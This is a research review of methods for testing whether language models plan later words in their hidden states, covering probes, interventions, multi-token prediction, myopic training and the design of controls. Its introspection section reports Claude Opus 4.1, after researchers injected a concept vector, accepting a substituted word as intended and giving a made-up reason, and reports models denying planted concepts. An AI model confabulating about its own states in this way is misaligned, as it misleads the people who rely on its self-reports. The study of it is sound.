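The researchers attribute this to the difference between human text and the model's own. In their account, an outside prompt leaves the target sequence uncertain, so the model starts from a general expectation. Its own output is more familiar and narrows the possibilities, so the plan shifts at first and then settles. The results only partly support this. With its own numbers, Llama produced a first number clearly nearer the true mean for 50, 10 and 0, but further away for 30 and −30. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two conditions was statistically significant.

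If the explanation is right, a neutral swap near the start of a text should change the ending more than a swap near the end. Testers could check this by making one swap at a time at several positions. They would have to keep the number of words left to write the same, because a late swap also leaves less room for the ending to change.

### Asking whether the model meant a word

People often notice when they have said something they didn't intend. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can do something similar. A model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

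A model could give this reply by inferring from the sentence that "bread" was an unlikely answer. To test whether it also uses its earlier hidden states, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the states at the sentence, before the inserted answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and gave a made-up reason for it. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, Lindsey added a vector for an unrelated word. Adding the "bread" vector only after the answer did not have a similar effect. The model's reply therefore depends partly on what its hidden states represented before the word appeared.

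Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. The success rate of about 20% that Lindsey reports for Opus 4.1 comes from a different test, in which the model had to detect and name a concept that Lindsey had added to its hidden states.

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B. The model answered a request and then judged whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. After "Think of a food", it correctly detected the inserted "Haggis is". The researchers then replaced the stored states for that request with those for a request to describe haggis, but left the text unchanged. In four of five subject areas, this reduced the probability of a "prefilled" verdict from at least 0.56 to below 0.01. The model seems to compare its answer with the stored states. But these states also represent what the user asked for, so the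 model may be checking whether the answer fits the request rather than an intention of its own.

Denials are weak evidence as well. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had added a concept to its earlier hidden states. After it read a document arguing that such introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. And in Lindsey's experiment the word came immediately after the states in question, so even a reliable judgement would show only that the model had prepared its next word, not the end of a sentence.

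### Several tokens from one state

In an ordinary language model, every token can be a response to the tokens before it. Multi-token prediction removes this possibility by training a model to predict several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state. In the simplest design, a separate output layer predicts each of these tokens without receiving the other layers' predictions.

This design could provide a test of commitment. Take the earlier example in which the nouns that need "an" have a total probability of 0.60 and those that need "a" have 0.40. If one output layer samples the article and another independently samples the noun, they will clash in

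$$0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.48$$

of cases, producing phrases like "an clerk". A model that had committed to one noun would give both the noun and its article a probability near 1, so the two would almost always match. The test requires sampling, because under greedy decoding even an uncommitted model would write "an accountant". Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Developers often use multi-token prediction to generate text faster. In *MemoSight*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft several tokens in one pass and check them in a second pass, keeping those that match what the model would have written one token at a time. Together with a method for compressing earlier reasoning, this made the models 56% faster. The number of drafted tokens that pass the check shows how far ahead a model can predict, but a high number doesn't imply a plan, because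 stock phrases would pass too.

Other researchers hope that predicting further ahead will make models better at planning. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters in several ways and tested them on Countdown, a game in which a player combines four numbers to reach a target. A good first step depends on what can follow it. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, a player can start with 7 × 3 = 21, then add 5 and subtract 2, but starting with 5 × 7 = 35 makes the target unreachable.

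Their own method trains the model to predict its later hidden states instead of later tokens. The table compares it with two methods that predict tokens. The Countdown figures are for models trained to look four tokens ahead. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a short story.

| Training | Countdown | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 46.4% | 43.6% |
| Several tokens, Meta's linear version | 55.8% | 42.8% |
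| Several tokens, DeepSeek's version | 55.4% | 35.7% |
| Later hidden state (LightMTP-S) | 55.5% | 43.3% |

After each step, the models trained to look further ahead also kept the target within reach more often than the model trained only on the next token. But Czinczoll and colleagues removed the extra output layer of their own method after training, so their models wrote one token at a time in the tests. The results show that the training improved the hidden states for planning, but they don't show that the models could do without feedback.

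### Latent lookahead

Noci and colleagues let a model work on later tokens before it writes the next one. The model repeatedly feeds its hidden state back in as if it were another token, for a set number of steps. Training pushes the first of these extra states to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The extra states can influence one another, so a problem three tokens ahead can change the choice of the next token. In a Sudoku, for instance, a cell might allow 1 or 3 until the model computes that a later cell in the same row must be 3, which leaves 1 for the earlier cell.

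The researchers trained small two-layer models on puzzles. For comparison, another model received the same number of meaningless "pause" tokens, which allowed more computation without training it to look ahead.

| Task | Next token only | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding a connection in a network (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
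| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The same method allows a direct test of working without feedback. Noci and colleagues had the model write several tokens from one round of lookahead. The model could prepare later tokens, but it solved fewer small Sudokus this way than when it wrote only one token from each round.

We can conclude little about ordinary models from these results, because the training may have created the ability it was meant to reveal. When Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to models that had already learned from ordinary text, it made little difference. On a set of school maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model's score rose from 38.0% to at most 39.0%. They suggest that such models may already have learned to look ahead, but they also report that the models seemed to struggle to learn the new method, which could also explain the small gain.

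### Why correct earlier tokens can weaken planning

Models trained on next-token prediction failed Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task because they learned to follow one connection at a time from the correct earlier steps. The researchers call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

Once a model has learned this shortcut, only the first step still gives it a training signal for looking ahead, and that signal is very weak. To get the first step right, the model has to trace the path back from the goal through several operations, and one wrong operation spoils the result. With 10 candidate operations at each of 5 stages, the model may have to search $10^5$ = 100,000 combinations, with no sign of progress until it finds the right one.

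The experiments fit this account. With $d$ paths to choose from, the models found the right one about $1/d$ of the time, no better than chance, even after they had learned 200,000 examples perfectly. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training them to write the path backwards from the goal made the task much easier, because each point has only one predecessor. Hiding the correct earlier tokens also helped, but only on some of the easier networks.

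Later work confirms the failure, but results for multi-token prediction as a remedy are mixed. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level performance from next-token training. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction solves a simple version of the task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), however, reports that multi-token prediction failed on some shapes of network, while a method that predicts the next hidden state solved nearly all of them.

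### Does reinforcement learning restore the pressure to plan?

Reinforcement learning would add little on the path-finding task, although in general it should encourage planning, because it rewards a model for complete answers that it has written itself. The reward on this task depends only on whether the first step is right, and next-token training already supplies the right first step for every example. The model would still face the same search, unless it could write out the path starting from the goal before answering.

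*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) supports the idea that written steps are what matters. The task is to multiply a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. Some training examples are short and give only the answer, while others are long and show the steps. The paper proves that the first round of reinforcement learning is equivalent to next-token training with a different mix of short and long answers. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are long and all correct, and the other 80 are short and half correct by luck. Keeping only the correct answers leaves 20 long and 40 short, so the share of long answers rises from a fifth to a third. The model learns to write out its steps more often, which is different from planning in its hidden states.

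The best evidence from a large model concerns a related ability, recognising its own writing. G. and Lindsey compared versions of OLMo-3 32B saved after each stage of training. They measured whether the model's predictions had lower entropy on its own text than on text by other models, which would suggest such recognition. This difference was absent in the base model and appeared after training on example answers, but only where the text was in the position of the assistant's reply. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended it to other positions, and reinforcement learning then widened it modestly. Reinforcement learning, the only one of these stages that trains a model on text it is currently producing, therefore isn't necessary for the effect.

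Recognising its own text could help a model keep to a plan, but it isn't planning. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning on plans in hidden states. Researchers could isolate it by running the word-replacement test on the same model before and after reinforcement learning, without letting it write any reasoning. They would also need to test a version given the same amount of extra next-token training instead, in case any extra training has the same effect.

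## Checking the tests against internal states and controls

Before Averbeck's monkeys began to draw a shape, the neural patterns for all its strokes were active. Such preparatory activity is the sixth sign of a serial plan. It is the easiest sign to study in a language model because researchers can read every hidden state exactly, repeat a run as often as they like, and change one state while leaving the others alone.

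Researchers can also use hidden states to check the behavioural tests. Suppose a model usually writes "an" before "accountant". If this is due to planning, the states before the article should contain information about the noun, and removing that information should lower the model's score. The article interventions and the rhyme steering both follow this logic. However, the model may not use the information researchers find, and researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place. Internal checks can therefore confirm a behavioural result more easily than they can overturn it.

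### Reading later words from one state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied what a single hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", this model writes "New York". It predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", but that state might also contain information about "York".

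The researchers first trained linear maps to predict later tokens from one state. They also transplanted the state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether the model would write "New York" there. This worked best when they replaced the words of the unrelated prompt with vectors trained to bring out the state's information about later tokens.

This version identified later tokens with just over 48% accuracy at the best layer. Guessing the token after next from only the next token, using counts of word pairs, was right 20.1% of the time. The method worked about as well for names of several tokens as for other text, so stored names like "New York" don't explain the result. Accuracy for later tokens was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token was highest in the last layer.

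Word pairs are a weak baseline for the transplant experiments, in which the model received the correct next token before it predicted the one after. Once "New" is in the text, GPT-J could often guess "York" without the transplanted state, and it guesses much better than a table of word pairs. A stricter comparison would use the same trained prompt with a state from an unrelated text. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages, and they looked no more than four tokens ahead.

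*Where's the Plan?* found that information about upcoming tokens fades quickly in ordinary text. Linear probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from token frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word was also about eight tokens away on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately. The ordinary text served as a negative control, showing that hidden states don't always contain information about words that far ahead.

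### Predicting properties of the whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for broader properties of an answer. They trained small probes on a model's hidden states for the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six properties:

- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that would appear in a story
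- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version with further training. The probes predicted all six properties better than chance, and generally did better on the versions with further training. They also worked on other datasets of the same kind, though less accurately. Within a model family, the properties were easier to predict in larger models.

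A prompt can reveal a lot about the answer. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer reply than a question about the capital of France. Dong and colleagues compared their predictions of categories, such as the animal, with random guessing. A better comparison would be a predictor given only the prompt's text, like those that Jung and colleagues used for stories.

The researchers also tracked two of the properties while the model wrote. The probes were accurate at the start of the answer, less accurate in the middle and more accurate again near the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough text to make the outcome clear. However, they had trained the probes on states from the prompt, so accuracy could also dip if the model stored the same information in a different form while writing.

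When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. Most of the further-trained models did only slightly better, and the probes far outperformed both. A model's statement that it has no plan is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

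Hanna and Ameisen use the example of counting 0, 2, 4, 6 to show that a probe can succeed without a plan. They tested this objection on the animal task from Dong and colleagues.

They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. They kept only the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, which the original study had also used, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was similar to the original result. The probe scored nearly 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models and below 0.5 for the others.

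Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal. In every layer, they replaced the states at the first prompt's last token with those from the second prompt. If these states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. Every model did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. Llama-3 8B responded more often than the Qwen-3 models, but still rarely.

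The information the probe found therefore had little effect on the animal. But the model may have relied on states elsewhere in the prompt, which the researchers left unchanged. In the couplet experiments, most models kept using the last word of the first line even though a probe could find the rhyme at the line break. Replacing the states at every position would not show which ones the model relied on, because it would amount to giving the model the other prompt. Testers could instead replace the states in one part of the prompt at a time.

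Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that backward planning occurred. One continuation described "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals. They did not repeat the other five tasks, so the objection remains untested for properties such as length.

### Training without an incentive to prepare

A probe doesn't show why a model has information about later tokens. The model may compute the information only to help with those tokens, which is called pre-caching, or the information may be left over from work on the current token, which is called breadcrumbs. In 2024, Wu and colleagues changed how they trained the model to find out how much came from each.

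Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors. Let $\ell_j$ be the error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. (The weights are the same at every position, but the labels show where each effect comes from.) The total signal for adjusting the weights is

$$\sum_{i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j,$$

where $\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$ describes how a change in the computation at position $i$ would affect the error at position $j$. Terms with $i = j$ improve each position's own prediction. Terms with $i < j$ adjust earlier computation to reduce later errors, so they reward pre-caching.

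Wu and colleagues removed the terms with $i < j$ and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still use the states at earlier positions, but training never adjusts those states to improve later predictions. The difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

The first test used the task described earlier, with random numbers and a switch, in which the output is sometimes a sum of ten sines. The table shows the errors for different settings of the switch. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26.

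| How often the sum is needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary model computed the sine of each number in its first layer and added up the earlier sines in its second. The myopic model had to work out all ten sines at once, which was too hard for it. The probe results are unusually convincing because the probes were linear. A random number $x$ has almost no linear relationship with $\sin(10x)$, so the probes could not have computed the sines themselves.

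The results for ordinary language were less clear. Wu and colleagues trained models on 64-token texts, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but using the ordinary model's states for earlier positions | 3.26 |
| Current token only | 5.33 |

The last model is a word-pair generator, because it predicts each token from the one before. Access to the earlier text lowered the loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training. The myopic model therefore gained 94% of the benefit of context, although its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. The third model could specialise in predicting the current token, since another model supplied its earlier states, yet its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The ordinary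 model seems to lose very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what a model of this size does.

They then continued training eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with both methods. The myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards, which suggests that larger models do more pre-caching. But these models had already gone through ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation they had learned.

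The researchers also found signs of pre-caching in multiplication. When they padded the numbers with zeros, the ordinary model became more accurate, as if it were using those positions to work on the answer, while the myopic model's accuracy for pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

### What later work changed

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identified another way for a model to acquire information that doesn't help predict the next token, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns a computation because the result is useful at position 50, it may also perform that computation at position 10, where the result has no immediate use. Myopic training does not prevent this, so even a myopic model can contain information that becomes useful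 only later.

In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, probes can often read the contents of squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, circuit sharing had an estimated influence of 2.9 to 9.9, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. Much of what looks like preparation may therefore be a side effect of using the same weights at every position.

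Pre-caching was essential in one of their small tasks. The first part of each text was random, and the second part repeated whichever tokens had most often followed "A" in the first. While reading the random part, a two-layer model has to mark each token that follows an "A", even though the mark has no use until the second part. Myopic models could not learn to do this.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the issue as a conflict within each hidden state, which must both predict the next token and prepare information for later positions. The 2024 result for GPT-2 is also weak evidence about today's much larger models. Since then, experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3 have found that these models represent particular later words, and that these representations affect the words that come before them.

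The myopia gap does not measure planning as defined earlier, either. A representation of "accountant" helps a model choose "an" as its next word, so myopic training would reward it. A myopic model could therefore plan, and an ordinary model can pre-cache without planning.

### How far ahead preparation reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's states for the opening text reveal about its states at later tokens. Hidden states contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the researchers trained a network to summarise each group of states with a single code from a fixed list. They then calculated the mutual information between the code $a$ for the opening and the code $b$ for a later state:

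$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. Suppose there are two equally common codes for the opening and two for the later state. If the opening code always determines the later one, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it predicts the later one correctly 75% of the time, the mutual information is only 0.19 bits.

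The researchers trained models on two artificial tasks. In one, the models wrote sentences in an invented grammar. The mutual information was highest for the first token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. The other was a path-finding task like Bachmann and Nagarajan's, with a shuffled list of connections. In this task, the opening states remained informative about later steps. On short paths, they contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

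Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy that didn't reach the goal. When a next-token model solved a short problem, its opening states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the correct path it did not take as with the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was 1.45. The list of connections includes the decoy, so if the model had merely stored the list, its states should not have had more information about the other correct path than about the decoy.

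The researchers also trained models to predict several tokens at once, but found no consistent difference in planning between the two training methods. They used mutual information only to compare results within an experiment, not to measure how much a model plans. They didn't alter the states, so the measure has the same weakness as a probe. The opening may contain information about a later step because the text largely determines that step, whether or not the model prepares for it.

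### Negative controls

A behavioural test needs a negative control, a system that should fail if the test measures planning. The simplest is a word-pair generator, which is a chain in Lashley's sense. If it passes, the test detects only links between neighbouring words. Its failure would be only weak evidence that the test measures planning, because any model that uses more of the text will do better. Testers could add a generator that uses the last five or ten words to show how much of the score comes from local context.

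A myopic model is a stricter control because it uses the whole text and writes almost as well as an ordinary model. Testers should train it on the same data as an ordinary model of the same size. It works best for tests of preparation that has no immediate use. In the list of one-word answers described earlier, for example, preparing "dog" early does not help a model write "yellow".

If a myopic model scores high on the tests for articles and rhymes, the test may be faulty, or the model may have learned to represent a later word because it helps with the current one. Testers should therefore run the same interventions on the myopic control as on the target model. The interventions also need a negative control, such as altering an equal number of random features.

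### Positive controls

A positive control is a model known to prepare for later tokens, so it should pass the test. Without one, a low score could mean either that the target model doesn't plan or that the test can't detect planning. Models trained on the sine task are good candidates for testing a probe, since ordinary models solve that task and myopic ones don't. Path-finding models are less certain candidates because some training methods produce models that fail the task, so testers must first confirm that the control has learned it.

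Other models have preparation built into their training. Noci and colleagues trained extra hidden states to predict tokens several steps ahead. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) describes a model that receives the beginning and end of a text and learns to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end.

Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, gave a small GPT-2 model an external planner. They sorted sentences into groups by meaning and trained the planner to predict which groups the next sentences would belong to. GPT-2 received these predictions as it wrote. Testers using this setup would know the plan and could replace it with another. But the plans improved GPT-2's own predictions only slightly, so testers should first check that replacing a plan changes the text.

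Most of these models can't write a couplet or answer a riddle, so they can't take the same behavioural tests as the target. One solution, which nobody appears to have published, is to train a copy of the target model on an artificial rule. The copy would answer riddles in sentences that end with the answer, beginning each sentence with "Well" if the answer starts with a vowel sound and "Now" if it doesn't. If the copy follows the rule on new riddles, it must have worked out at least the first sound of the answer before it wrote anything.

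### What a score of 70% means

Suppose each model takes a 200-item test. The target model scores 70%, a myopic negative control scores 65% and a positive control scores 90%.

The positive control beat the negative one by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 33. The test can therefore distinguish these two models. The target beat the negative control by 5 points, with an interval of about −4 to 14, so the difference could be due to chance. With 2,000 items per model and the same scores, the interval would be about 2 to 8, and the difference would probably be real. (These intervals treat the three sets of answers as independent. Testers who use the same items for every model should compare the models item by item.)

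Even then, the target would be only a fifth of the way from the negative control to the positive one:

$$\frac{70 - 65}{90 - 65} = 0.20$$

The model may plan weakly on all the items, or be slightly better at language in general, so this does not mean that it plans on 20% of them. A model can get most of the target's score without an incentive to prepare, so 70% is not good evidence of planning. The target may still plan, though, because it could use planning to reach many of the answers that the control reaches in another way.

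The same score of 70% would mean something different with other controls:

| Negative control | Target | Positive control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70% | 90% | Little evidence of planning |
| 30% | 70% | 90% | The target has an ability the negative control lacks, possibly planning |
| 65% | 70% | 68% | The test can't detect planning |

In the first case, testers could look for items on which the negative control does badly. They should choose these items using one set of answers and score them on another. Otherwise they will pick some items that the control got wrong by chance, and its score will seem to improve when they test it again.

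### An order for the tests

Behavioural tests are cheap and can cover thousands of items, while interventions take more work and require access to the hidden states. A sensible order is therefore:

1. **Check the ability.** Give the model the early words and confirm that it can produce the later one.
2. **Run the behavioural test on the controls.** If the positive control does no better than the negative one, revise the test.
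3. **Test the target model.** Use new items, and decide in advance what counts as success.
4. **Probe the hidden states.** Compare the probe with a predictor that has only the text, and try several positions and layers.
5. **Intervene.** Alter the states at an early position, then check both the later word and the words before it. Make changes of the same size in random directions for comparison.
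6. **Repeat on another task.** A model that plans its articles may still improvise its rhymes.

A poor result in step 3 or 4 shouldn't always end the investigation. The mid-sized Qwen-3 models often chose the wrong article, but they responded when researchers boosted their features for the noun. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

When results are mixed, testers should report every result and claim only what the evidence directly supports:

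| Result | What testers may claim |
|---|---|
| The target clearly beats the negative control | Behaviour consistent with planning |
| A probe beats a text-only predictor | Information about the later word is present |
| Altering the early state changes the later word | Forward planning |
| The same change also alters the words before it to suit the new word | Forward and backward planning |

Testers should not average these results into a single planning score, because a strong probe result can't make up for a failed intervention. If the intervention also failed on the positive control, they should call the question undecided. For each claim, they should give the model, the task, the position of the altered state and the distance to the later word. For Qwen3 32B writing couplets, for example, they could report that information about the rhyme was present at the line break, that the model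 hardly used it there, and that the rhyme depended mainly on a word already in the text.
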